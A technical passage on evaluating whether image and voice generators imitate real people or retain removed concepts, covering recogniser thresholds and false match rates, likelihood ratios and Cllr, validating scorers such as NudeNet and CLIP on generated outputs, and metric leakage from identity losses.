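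Apila used one recogniser, EdgeFace-S, and two synthetic datasets. FLUXSyn-ID has 14,889 invented people with document-style and live images, and Syn-Multi-PIE has 10,000 with controlled changes in pose and lighting. Apila scored 100 million non-mated pairs from each dataset and found the thresholds for several target FMRs. The table shows four of these thresholds and the results of applying them to other data, including CFPW, a set of real photographs taken in unconstrained conditions.

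| Target FMR | FLUXSyn-ID threshold | Syn-Multi-PIE threshold | FMR of the FLUXSyn-ID threshold on Syn-Multi-PIE | FNMR of the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold on CFPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.492 | 0.640 | 2.39% | 28.47% |
| 0.05% | 0.518 | 0.663 | 1.56% | 34.52% |
| 0.01% | 0.570 | 0.708 | 0.57% | 48.78% |
| 0.001% | 0.630 | 0.725 | 0.13% | 67.62% |

At a target false match rate of 0.1%, the threshold set on FLUXSyn-ID let through 24 times as many false matches as intended on Syn-Multi-PIE, the other synthetic set. The threshold set on Syn-Multi-PIE was too strict and rejected more than a quarter of the mated pairs in CFPW. Pooling the two synthetic sets gave a threshold of 0.567, which still rejected 14.21% of those pairs.

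The thresholds differ because, at an FMR of 0.1%, each depends only on the highest 1 in 1,000 non-mated scores. The average non-mated score was 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE, which accounts for 0.092 of the 0.148 gap between the thresholds. The remaining 0.056 comes from the highest scores lying further above the average in Syn-Multi-PIE.

A small shift in non-mated scores matters more when the target FMR is stricter. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The threshold for an FMR of 0.1% is 0.47, and for 0.001% it is 0.61. If the mean rises by 0.05 on a new dataset, the first FMR becomes about 0.38%, nearly four times its target, and the second becomes about 0.006%, six times its target. Apila's data show the same pattern, with an FMR 24 times the target at 0.1% and 132 times the target at 0.001%.

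The FNMR on CFPW was also high partly because mated scores there averaged only 0.692, which put the threshold of 0.640 close to the middle of their distribution. On Color FERET, a set of controlled portraits in which mated pairs averaged 0.876, the same threshold rejected only 0.33% of mated pairs. The FLUXSyn-ID threshold rejected no mated pairs in FERET, and Apila concludes that it transfers reasonably well to controlled photographs. But its FMR there was 0.0007%, about 140 times lower than the target. This strictness caused no visible harm because the mated and non-mated scores in FERET are so far apart.

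Apila also tested morphs, an attack that blends two people's faces into one image so that both might pass as the person shown. At the 0.1% setting, the FLUXSyn-ID threshold, which had worked better on ordinary photographs, accepted 73% of morphs as the person they resembled less, compared with 14% for the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold.

The study tested one small recogniser, with 3.65 million parameters compared with about 65 million for a large ArcFace model, so its exact figures may not apply to other recognisers. Razeghi's results suggest that the problem is not limited to EdgeFace. When Razeghi set thresholds for an FMR of 0.1% on real photographs and applied them to pairs of rendered faces, the three recognisers had FMRs of 7.33%, 2.55% and 9.06%. *Doctor Trigger* (2026), a paper on face verification, applied a threshold set on one dataset of faces in video to another and found false rejection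 rates from zero to about 125 times the target.

An audit for imitation usually compares a generated face with a real photograph. Scores from pairs of real faces or pairs of synthetic faces are not a reliable guide to that comparison, so the evaluator needs non-mated scores (scores for pairs that do not share an identity) from comparing generated faces with real people.

### One output against many people

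When an audit compares each output with everyone in a training set, false matches accumulate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an unrelated face matches at least one of $N$ people is

$$P = 1 - (1-\mathrm{FMR})^N.$$

The earlier figure of 63% is one entry in this table:

| People compared | FMR of 0.1% | FMR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
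| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

When the result is small, it is close to $N$ times the FMR. An evaluator who wants no more than 1% of unrelated faces to match anyone among 1,000 people therefore needs an FMR of about 0.001%. Apila's thresholds missed their target by the largest factor at that setting.

Police systems that search for faces in a crowd have the same problem on a larger scale. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such system against a watchlist of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 55 on the vendor's own scale, the system raised a false alert 0.17% of the times that someone not on the list walked past. Dividing by 180,000 gives a false match rate (FMR) of roughly 1 in 100 million per comparison. An FMR of 0.1% would have produced about 180 false matches each time someone walked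 past.

Scaling its result, the laboratory expects 1 false alert in 5,700 with a list of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 with a list of 1,800. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) gives similar figures for another vendor's system at a threshold of 0.6, about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images and 1 in 60,000 with 1,000. Even within one system, then, the false alert rate at a threshold of 0.6 can differ tenfold depending on the size of the list.

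Real comparisons aren't independent. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) compared real recordings of other people with about 1,100 Japanese voice actors at the equal-error-rate threshold. Each recording matched 3.9 actors on average. If the comparisons had been independent, about 98% of the recordings would have matched at least one actor, but only 48.9% did, and those matched about eight each. The matches were uneven because some voices resemble many others while some resemble none. The expected number of false matches is still $N$ times the average FMR, but the formula for $P$ overstates how many outputs have at least one.

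Kato's study also shows why an imitation audit needs a baseline. The same recogniser, a general-purpose one trained on English speech, matched 46% of one cloning system's clones of the outsiders to an actor, and 54% of the other's. These rates are close to the 48.9% for the outsiders' real voices, so the matches are not evidence that the cloning systems copied the actors. Kato then made 60 fictitious voices from written descriptions alone. This recogniser matched ten of them to an actor, and another, trained on Japanese voice actors, matched seven. No voice was matched by both, which makes it unlikely that the generator was reproducing particular actors.

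Raising the threshold reduces such accidental matches but also loses correct ones. For clones of actors who were in the comparison group, moving the general-purpose recogniser to an FMR of 1% cut the share matched to the wrong actor from 19.0% to 0.3%, but the share matched to the right actor also fell, from 68.2% to 14.2%. Using a better-suited recogniser helped far more in this case than changing the threshold could. At the same FMR, the recogniser trained on voice actors matched 57.1% of the clones to the right actor and none to the wrong one.

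The same formula covers repeated sampling from a generator. If each image has a 0.1% chance of showing a recognisable likeness, a user who generates 1,000 images has a 63% chance of getting at least one. At 2% per image, 100 images give an 87% chance. These figures also assume independence, but images from one prompt tend to resemble one another. An evaluator who cares about persistent users should therefore draw many samples per prompt and count the prompts that produce at least one likeness. That count needs a stricter threshold, because every extra sample is another chance of a false match.

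### Likelihood ratios

A threshold discards information. At a threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.61 and 0.95 are both matches, although the second is usually much stronger evidence. Forensic scientists who compare voices and faces increasingly report a likelihood ratio instead:

$$\mathrm{LR}(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{same source})}{p(s \mid \text{different sources})}.$$

Suppose that in a calibration set, 12% of pairs of photographs of the same person score between 0.55 and 0.65, and 0.12% of pairs of different people do. A score in that range is then 100 times as probable if the two photographs show the same person as if they don't, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. If 2.4% of different-person pairs in another dataset scored in that range, and the same-person share were still 12%, the likelihood ratio would be only 5.

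A ratio of 100 does not mean that the photographs show the same person with 99% probability. That probability also depends on the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the score:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \mathrm{LR} \times \text{prior odds}.$$

Suppose a generated face shows one of 10,000 people, each equally likely beforehand. The prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 9,999. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 100 to 9,999, which is a probability of 100/10,099, or about 1%. Counting people gives the same answer. About 12 of the 9,999 others would score in the range by chance, and the right person has a 12% chance of doing so, so the probability is 0.12/(0.12 + 12), or about 1%.

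If the prior odds are even, perhaps because the prompt names the person, the same ratio gives a probability of 99%. In court, the examiner reports the ratio and leaves the prior to the judge or jury. An auditor who wants to state a probability has to supply a prior and say where it came from, such as a pilot sample in which people who know the subjects identified the likenesses.

The hypotheses also change when a generator is involved. In an ordinary voice comparison, "different sources" means that somebody else was speaking. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that in a suspected impersonation the examiner must also ask whether the resemblance came from the speaker's own speech or from an artificial reproduction of it. For an audit of memorisation, the hypotheses are that the generator drew on a particular person's data and that it did not. The denominator should therefore come from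 outputs that could not have drawn on that person's data, such as those of a similar generator trained without their recordings.

Counting pairs in narrow ranges soon runs out of data, so evaluators often fit a curve. Logistic regression, also called Platt scaling when it is used to calibrate scores, treats the logarithm of the odds that a pair is mated as a straight line in the score. Since those odds depend on how many pairs of each kind are in the calibration data, the evaluator subtracts that part:

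$$\ln \mathrm{LR}(s) = a + bs - \ln\frac{n_\text{mated}}{n_\text{non-mated}}.$$

With equal numbers of pairs, the last term is zero. If the fit gives $a=-8$ and $b=20$, for example, a score of 0.4 has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. A score of 0.6 has a ratio of $e^4$, or about 55, and a score of 0.3 has a ratio of about 1/7.

Tang and Groh show how much this step can matter. Among their eleven voice models, resemblyzer best predicted which pairs listeners would judge to be the same speaker. Its raw similarities ranked the pairs fairly well but were poor probabilities, differing from the share of listeners who answered "same" by 0.34 on average. After a logistic fit, its probabilities for the majority answer had a calibration error of only 0.03.

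A fit on real recordings doesn't fully apply to cloned voices. Tang and Groh fitted a line to predict listeners' answers from similarity on 900 real pairs, then applied it to 8,900 pairs with a cloned or blended voice. For all eleven models, listeners answered "same" to high-scoring synthetic pairs less often than the line predicted. One commercial system made all of these voices, so the size of the effect may be specific to it.

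### Checking likelihood ratios with Cllr

A system can produce likelihood ratios that are consistently too extreme. The standard check is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, $C_{llr}$, which researchers first developed for speaker verification. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give it as

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{LR}_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j}\log_2\!\left(1+\mathrm{LR}_j\right)\right],$$

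where the first sum runs over $N_1$ mated pairs and the second over $N_2$ non-mated pairs. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always answers 1 scores exactly 1, because every logarithm is then $\log_2 2$. Confident mistakes are expensive. A non-mated pair with a ratio of 2 adds 1.6 to its sum, while one with a ratio of 100 adds 6.7.

Suppose a system gives four mated pairs ratios of 100, 20, 5 and 0.5, and four non-mated pairs ratios of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 2. Its $C_{llr}$ is 0.48. An overconfident system that reports the fourth power of each ratio ranks the pairs in the same order, so the trade-off between FMR and FNMR is unchanged. But the mated pair at 0.5 drops to 0.06, the non-mated pair at 2 rises to 16, and $C_{llr}$ increases to 1.02. This is slightly worse than the score of 1 an evaluator would get by ignoring the system and treating every ratio as 1.

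To separate the two kinds of error, testers use the true labels to find the ratios that give the lowest $C_{llr}$ while keeping the pairs in the same order. This minimum, $C_{llr}^{min}$, reflects imperfect discrimination, and the rest of $C_{llr}$ reflects poor calibration. In the example, $C_{llr}^{min}$ is 0.25 for both systems, so poor calibration adds 0.23 for the first system and 0.77 for the overconfident one. Refitting the curve can reduce the calibration part, but reducing the 0.25 requires a better scorer.

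There is no general pass mark for $C_{llr}$ below 1. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood-ratio systems, of which 80 reported $C_{llr}$. The best values per dataset ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison, and they suspect that the datasets explain more of this variation than the methods do. $C_{llr}$ also penalises misleading evidence equally in both directions, whereas for a safety claim, errors that favour the claim usually matter more. It is best used to check the ratios before relying on them, on pairs that were not used in the fit. *Calculation of likelihood ratios for inference of biological sex*, a paper on skeletal remains, adds that the test data should represent the relevant population and the conditions of the case.

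### Reporting a mean, a match rate or a curve

Most published evaluations use a simpler summary of the similarities, most commonly the mean, which can hide the outputs that matter. For example, if every image from generator A scores 0.5 against a real person, while half of generator B's images score 0.9 and half score 0.1, both generators have a mean of 0.5.

| Generator | Mean similarity | Match rate at 0.4 | Match rate at 0.6 |
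|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

If the worry is near-copies of real people, B is clearly worse, but the mean doesn't show it. The match rate does at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.4 it makes B look better.

Ren and colleagues' match-rate curve gives the share of outputs that reach each threshold:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\}.$$

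The curve gives both match rates and the mean similarity. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve between thresholds of 0 and 1, so it gives the same weight to a threshold that most strangers reach as to one that almost none reach.

A curve still needs error rates for its thresholds. Ren and colleagues, who work for the company whose product leads their benchmark, report that the product's advantage is largest above 0.6, but they give no false match rate (FMR) for any threshold. The recognisers in Razeghi's study needed thresholds of only 0.24 to 0.35 for an FMR of 0.1% on real photographs. If ArcFace behaved similarly on Ren and colleagues' images, outputs scoring somewhat below 0.6 would also be convincing matches, and the product's advantage above 0.6 would be only in how closely its outputs match.

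An evaluator can fix this by marking the FMR along the horizontal axis and plotting a second curve for unrelated real people. In an invented audit, 3% of generated faces imitate one of 1,000 people in the training set, and the recogniser catches all of them at each threshold. Assuming independent comparisons, the two curves would pass through these points:

| FMR per comparison | Generated faces that match someone | Unrelated real faces that match someone |
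|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 64% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 4% | 1% |

The generator is the same in every row. The 64% rate would look alarming if reported alone, but almost all of those matches are accidental. At the strictest setting, about three-quarters of the matches are real imitations. Anyone reporting a single headline rate should choose the threshold before scoring the generator's outputs and include the baseline rate.

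## Testing the scorer on generated faces, voices and images

A recogniser calibrated on real photographs can still give wrong answers on generated ones. Generators leave traces that cameras and microphones don't, and a scorer trained only on real data hasn't been trained to ignore them. Generated samples may also vary less than real ones. If a generator gives its invented people similar faces, those faces score higher against one another than photographs of different real people do, which may partly explain why Apila's two synthetic datasets needed such different thresholds. Classifiers that estimate a person's age or gender can also make mistakes on generated faces.

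Generators altered so that they no longer draw a particular thing tend to produce the strangest images. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark for such alterations, removed "apple" from the open image generator Stable Diffusion and then asked for an orange. Several of the altered models drew orange-coloured images without the fruit's characteristic features. After the Lexus logo was removed, long descriptions of it produced images in which the logo was ambiguous. People can reasonably disagree about whether such an image shows the concept, and a detector trained on ordinary photographs probably had nothing like it in its training data.

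### How developers score concept removal

To check a removal, a developer runs prompts that used to produce the concept and counts the images that still contain it. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its prompt. A drop after the alteration is supposed to mean that the concept is gone, but the score depends on everything in the prompt. If the concept is an apple and the prompt is "a red apple on the table", the score can fall because the table disappeared, or stay fairly high because the table is still there.

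CLIP accuracy adds an anchor phrase, which describes something the image might show instead. An image counts as containing the target if

$$\cos(e_\text{image}, e_\text{target}) > \cos(e_\text{image}, e_\text{anchor}),$$

where each $e$ is a CLIP embedding. With "church" as the target and "bird" as the anchor, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the result depends on the anchor. A town hall would probably count as a church here, because it looks even less like a bird.

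Other evaluations use a specialised detector for each kind of concept, such as NudeNet for nudity. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, labels a whole image as safe or harmful. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector recognises about 2,300 famous people, and general object classifiers identify things like bicycles and cats.

Wei and colleagues define a generator's erasing ability as the share of images in which the classifier does not find the concept. This share can be high even when nothing has been erased. Unaltered Stable Diffusion scored 96.0% on prompts that described celebrities without naming them, because it rarely drew the right person. It scored 57.3% on prompts that requested company logos by name. Either the generator often failed to draw the logo or the detector often failed to find it, and the score alone doesn't show which. An erasing score is therefore hard to interpret without the unaltered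 generator's score on the same prompts.

### Checking the metrics against labelled images

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests most of these metrics on images with known labels. The test covers nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, and half the images show the target. Some are real images from the detectors' datasets, some come from Stable Diffusion's training data, and Stable Diffusion generated the rest from prompts with and without the target words.

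The table gives results for 8,000 generated images each for nudity and Van Gogh's style, and 2,000 for each object. The specificities follow from the published accuracy and sensitivity, since half the images in each set show the target.

| Scorer | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Nudity | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| Q16 | Nudity | 5.8% | 99.2% |
| CLIP accuracy | Nudity | 99.4% | 56.4% |
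| CLIP accuracy | Van Gogh's style | 78.8% | 95.3% |
| CLIP accuracy | Church | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 (object classifier) | Church | 75.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (object classifier) | Parachute | 70.2% | 99.9% |

NudeNet almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed 43% of the images labelled as nude. Such misses can make a generator appear to have stopped drawing nudity when it hasn't. NudeNet did no better on real photographs, where it found only 50% of the nude images. Q16, however, seems to have particular trouble with generated images. Its sensitivity was 39% on the real photographs, 23% on Stable Diffusion's training images and 6% on the images that Stable Diffusion drew. A developer who relied on Q16 could therefore report 94% of the harmful images in that last group as harmless without having removed anything.

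CLIP accuracy made the opposite error on nudity. With "properly dressed" as the anchor, it found nearly every nude image but also flagged 44% of the others. It did very well on churches, but that test was probably easy. The images without churches came from prompts that left out the word, so few are likely to have shown similar-looking buildings such as castles or town halls. The plain CLIP score did worst. For both nudity and Van Gogh's style, the scores of images with and without the target overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them reliably.

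Some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors. The labels seem to follow the prompts, and Stable Diffusion's images don't always match their prompts. If a prompt described a naked person but the image showed them clothed, NudeNet would be right to detect no nudity. Liu and colleagues describe the dataset as manually selected, which should limit such errors, and they could hardly explain a sensitivity of 6%.

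They also trained a better scorer, which adds a small classifier for each of the four targets to CLIP's unchanged image network. They trained these classifiers on both real and generated images, and accuracy on generated test images was between 97.8% and 99.2%. So a scorer can be very accurate on a generator's images, at least after training on images from the same generator. But the generated test images all came from the unaltered Stable Diffusion, and Liu and colleagues then used the scorer to compare ten removal methods, whose images may look quite different.

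### Images from a generator with a concept removed

Wei and colleagues ran a small check on images of that kind. They used each of three removal methods (MACE, UCE and ESD) to remove bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants from Stable Diffusion. For each method and object, they drew 50 images at random and listed the everyday objects in them by hand, giving 600 labelled images in total. For comparison, they used 50 images per object from the unaltered model.

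They compared each classifier's list of objects, $P$, with the hand-made list, $T$, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}.$$

$J$ is the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If an image shows a cat and a couch and the classifier lists only the couch, $J$ is 1/2.

| Classifier | Unaltered generator | Three altered generators |
|---|---|---|
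| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 0.970 | 0.653 to 0.698 |
| CLIP, with a threshold of 0.265 | 0.965 | 0.488 to 0.519 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes captions | 1.000 | 0.354 to 0.395 |

Of the classifiers tested, ShareGPT4V did best on images from the unaltered generator and worst on images from the altered ones. An evaluator who chose a scorer by testing it on ordinary generated images would therefore have picked ShareGPT4V.

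The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. The unaltered generator received only prompts that named the object, while the altered ones also received descriptions that didn't name it, so some of the drop may come from the prompts. The index also mixes the two kinds of error. If an image shows only a couch and the classifier lists a couch and a cat, $J$ is again 1/2, although the classifier has invented a cat rather than missed one. Because the index covers every object in the picture, it doesn't measure the classifier's sensitivity to the removed object. Wei and colleagues checked only the object classifiers in this way, not the detectors they used for celebrities, art styles, nudity or logos.

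Still, a large drop in the scorer's accuracy is worrying, because before-and-after comparisons depend on the scorer making similar errors both times. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images show a gun before the removal, and a detector finds 90% of them. Afterwards, 300 images still show a gun, but the guns are misshapen and the detector finds only 40% of them. The developer reports a fall from 81% to 12%, when the actual fall was from 90% to 30%.

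In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) show examples in which a classifier gives similar verdicts on images from models altered to remove a concept, although the images visibly differ in how much of the concept remains. They don't measure how often this happens. Their remedy is to check whether the generator's internal features associated with the concept still respond. That could reveal a concept that doesn't show in the images, but they acknowledge that the measure may favour removal methods which, like their own, work on the same features.

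Newer evaluations often replace the specialised detectors with a vision-language model. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) ask Qwen2.5-VL yes-or-no questions about each image, and they call such models substantially more reliable than the older classifiers. ShareGPT4V's result is a reason to check that reliability for each altered generator. It doesn't rule out the approach, because answering one question about a cat is easier than writing a caption that mentions every object in the picture.

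Requiring two scorers to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Captioning models sometimes mention things that aren't there, so *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) counts a concept as still present only if a captioning model and a separate detector both find it. If each model finds 90% of the remaining guns and their misses are independent, requiring both to find a gun catches only 81%. To support a claim that the guns are gone, it would be safer to flag an image if either model finds one and then have a person check the flagged images.

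### Cloned voices

Speaker verifiers have a similar problem with cloned speech. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an ECAPA-TDNN verifier and set its threshold for a false match rate of 0.01% on real voices. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech per person.

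| Cloning system | Clones that the verifier accepted | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |

The verifier accepted cloned voices 4,000 to 8,000 times as often as would be expected from its false match rate (FMR) for real voices. Biometric testing measures ordinary accuracy separately from resistance to such attacks, and the ISO/IEC standard doesn't cover attack resistance. A recogniser can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still accept most artificial samples, so it needs a separate test on them.

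Every accepted clone is an error for a bank, but for an auditor checking whether a generator imitates real people, it is usually a correct detection, and the rejected clones are the concern. Between 17% and 57% of the clones fell below the threshold. Some may have been poor imitations, while others may have convinced a listener but been missed by the verifier. The study has no listeners' judgements to separate the two. It also doesn't report how many real recordings of the same speakers the verifier rejected, which would be the natural comparison.

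A clone detector classifies a recording as human or synthetic, regardless of who is speaking. An auditor might use one to test a claim such as "platforms can recognise this generator's speech". Hong and colleagues trained a detector on speech from their three cloning systems. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the same systems, but 24.84% on a set of 326 recordings, 169 of which came from eight other speech generators.

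The second test set is small, and most of its synthetic speech came from closed or demonstration-only systems, whose developers may have published their best samples. But the direction of the result is not in doubt. *TwinShift* tested several detectors while changing the speakers and the synthesis model separately, and *TwinShift* (2025) reports these average EERs:

| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
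|---|---|---|
| **Familiar synthesis model** | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| **New synthesis model** | 39.6% | 54.8% |

Guessing gives an EER of 50%, so detectors tested on a new model and new speakers did slightly worse than chance. Holding out only speakers, as testers usually do, would have revealed little of this.

Detectors can still work on unfamiliar generators. Hong and colleagues' detector had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from 2021, which predate all three cloning systems. Background noise was a bigger problem. When the speech was only 10 decibels louder than the noise, the EER on the familiar systems rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Adding simulated noise to the training data brought it down to 2.55%. Carbonneau and colleagues' recommendation to compare noise levels in real and generated recordings therefore makes sense for clone detectors too.

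A single error rate can also hide which kind of mistake a detector makes. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) presents a small detector with an EER of 0.021% on familiar sources, as good as the best neural detector in its comparison. On unfamiliar sources the detectors differed:

| Detector | Synthetic speech correctly flagged | Human speech correctly accepted |
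|---|---|---|
| The small detector | 82.5% to 99.5%, depending on the generator | 98.4% |
| Neural detectors | 94% to 100% | 71.8% to 90.7% |

An auditor who tested only on cloned voices would prefer the neural detectors and wouldn't notice that they misclassified between 9% and 28% of human recordings as synthetic. The auditor would then overstate how well platforms can recognise the generator's speech, because a platform can't use a detector that flags a quarter of its human speakers.

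### Labelling the generator's own outputs

The evaluator needs to know what errors the scorer makes on this generator's outputs after this intervention. The most direct way to find out is to have people label a sample of those outputs.

1. Produce the outputs with the exact model, settings and intervention that the claim covers. Include prompts that describe the concept without naming it, because removed concepts often come back that way. MACE's erasing score for objects was 98.6% when the prompt named the object and 70.5% when a long description replaced the name.
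2. Score everything, then draw a random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the unflagged ones. It is worth sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common. Record what share of each group is in the sample.
3. Mix in outputs from the unaltered generator and hide the scores, the prompts and the name of the model. A labeller who reads "a cat on a sofa" is more likely to see a cat in an ambiguous shape.
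4. Have at least two people label each output as "present", "partly present" or "absent", using a written definition. Decide beforehand whether "partly present" counts, and report the result both ways if it makes a difference.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for the altered and the unaltered generator.

The labellers have to be able to judge the property being scored. Anyone can recognise a fire hydrant, but labellers may need to know a person to judge a likeness of them. For cloned voices, labellers should hear each clone next to a real recording of the speaker.

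Many evaluators check only the outputs that the scorer flagged. That shows how many of the alarms are false, but not how many cases the scorer missed. Here is an invented example, in which an altered generator has drawn 10,000 images and a detector has flagged 240 of them as containing a gun:

| Group | Images | Labelled | Guns in the labelled sample | Estimated guns in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
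| Flagged | 240 | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,760 | 488 (1 in 20) | 5 | 5 × 20 = 100 |

About 300 images contain a gun and the detector found 200 of them, so its sensitivity is 67%. It also wrongly flagged 40 of the 9,700 images without a gun, so its specificity is 99.6%. Someone who forgot to multiply by 20 would calculate a sensitivity of 200/205, or 98%.

Five guns are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the number of missed guns is about 32 to 233, which puts the sensitivity between 46% and 86%. Labelling more of the unflagged images would narrow that range, but further work on the flagged ones would not help.

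A scorer passes if its errors are too small to overturn the claim. In the example, the upper end of the range is 433 images with a gun, or 4.3%. The detector can therefore support the claim that fewer than 5% of the images show a gun, but not that fewer than 4% do, even though the best estimate is 3%. If the claim is about a difference between two generators, or between one generator before and after a change, the scorer's errors also need to be similar on both sets of outputs.

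The pass applies only to the generator, intervention and kind of prompt in the sample, so the scorer needs retesting if any of them changes. In the example, retesting means labelling another 728 images, which takes each labeller about two hours at ten seconds per image.

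## Checking whether the generator and the scorer are independent

A score is weaker evidence if the generator has had a chance to learn which outputs score well. If a developer trains a generator to do well on ArcFace and then reports its ArcFace score, the score partly reflects that training. This misleading gain is called metric leakage. Scores can also mislead if an evaluator compares an output with the same photograph that the generator received, or if the generator and the scorer learned from the same data and so make the same mistakes.

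### Training the generator on the scorer

Developers of face generators often train them with an identity loss, a quantity that training reduces:

$$L_\text{id} = 1 - \cos(e_\text{generated}, e_\text{real}),$$

where each $e$ is an embedding from a face recogniser. Any change to the generator that raises the similarity lowers the loss. Some of these changes make the face look more like the person, while others affect only what the recogniser happens to measure.

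Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LAFR*, show the difference between two identity losses in a method for restoring blurred or heavily compressed photographs of faces. They trained one version with a loss based on CLIP and another with a loss based on ArcFace, using the same 600 photographs and settings.

| Measure | CLIP-based loss | ArcFace loss |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace distance from the original (lower is better) | 42.45 | 38.42 |
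| Error in the position of facial landmarks (lower is better) | 2.750 | 2.895 |
| DISTS, perceptual distance from the original (lower is better) | 0.1795 | 0.1858 |
| NIQE, image quality without a reference (lower is better) | 4.716 | 5.184 |
| PSNR, pixel accuracy (higher is better) | 26.26 | 25.92 |

The ArcFace loss improved the ArcFace distance by 9% and made every other measure worse. The paper's explanation is that ArcFace learns to ignore lighting, pose and texture, which a restored photograph has to get right. The differences are probably not noise, since the standard deviation was 0.29 for the ArcFace distance and 0.023 for the landmark error when the researchers retrained the CLIP-based version on three random sets of photographs. But they ran no human study, so the model trained with the ArcFace loss may have produced worse pictures that still looked more like the right people.

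GFPGAN, an older restoration method trained with an ArcFace loss, fits the pattern. Its ArcFace distance of 34.67 was the best of the ten methods that the paper tested under the same conditions, but its landmark error was 4.085. GFPGAN differs from the other methods in many ways, so the loss may not be the only reason for these results.

Leakage can also make a generator appear to imitate real people less than it does. A developer could train the generator to *lower* the ArcFace similarity between its outputs and the people in the training data. Some of that training would produce different faces, but some might only push the same faces below ArcFace's threshold, leaving them recognisable to the people's friends.

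A generator can also take the scoring model's embeddings as input. *AnyPhoto* feeds face-recognition embeddings into its generator and also trains it with an ArcFace loss. Adding the loss raised the similarity between generated faces and a photograph of the intended person from 0.215 to 0.424. The faces had hardly matched before, so much of this gain may well be real, but another ArcFace score can't measure how much of it a person would notice. CLIP scores for early versions of Stable Diffusion call for the same caution because those versions process prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

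### A generated face that scores above a real photograph

A score higher than real samples reach is one sign of leakage. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that put a target person's face into a photograph of somebody else. Most methods received 24 photographs of the target. The researchers scored each result by its average similarity to 24 other photographs of the target, and scored a real photograph of the target in the same way. The table shows the results for three face recognisers. InSwapper is a widely available face-swapping model, and GPT-Image is a commercial image generator that received eight photographs.

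| | ArcFace | AdaFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of the target | 0.677 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 0.690 | 0.706 |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.601 | 0.573 | 0.647 |
| GPT-Image | 0.414 | 0.369 | 0.567 |

InSwapper scored higher than the real photograph on ArcFace. But when raters saw its result next to MYSTIQUE's, they said MYSTIQUE's looked more like the target in 98% of 210 judgements.

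A perfect result would look like another photograph of the target, so it should score about 0.677. A score of 0.715 can't mean that the face resembles the target more closely than a real photograph would.

One likely cause is averaging. Suppose each photograph's embedding, scaled to length 1, is

$$e_i = a\,m + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;n_i,$$

where $m$ is the direction that all photographs of the person share, and $n_i$ is the effect of the pose, lighting and expression in photograph $i$. If those effects are unrelated from one photograph to the next, two photographs have a similarity of $a^2$, while $m$ itself has a similarity of $a$ to each of them. With $a^2 = 0.677$, $a$ is 0.82. An image whose embedding pointed exactly along $m$ would therefore score 0.82, well above what one photograph of the person typically scores against another.

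InSwapper takes an ArcFace embedding, and Cheng and colleagues gave it the average embedding of the 24 photographs, which lies close to $m$. When they gave it a single photograph, its score fell to 0.606. The real-photograph level is an average, so a sharp frontal portrait can exceed it. But when a generator's *average* is above that level, a further rise in the score is no longer evidence of a better likeness.

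The researchers also measured face shape on computer-rendered characters, whose true face shape is known. InSwapper's jawlines were off by 0.116, in units of half the distance between the eyes. Leaving the other character's face in place would have given an error of 0.128, so InSwapper had barely changed the jaw. MYSTIQUE's error was 0.083.

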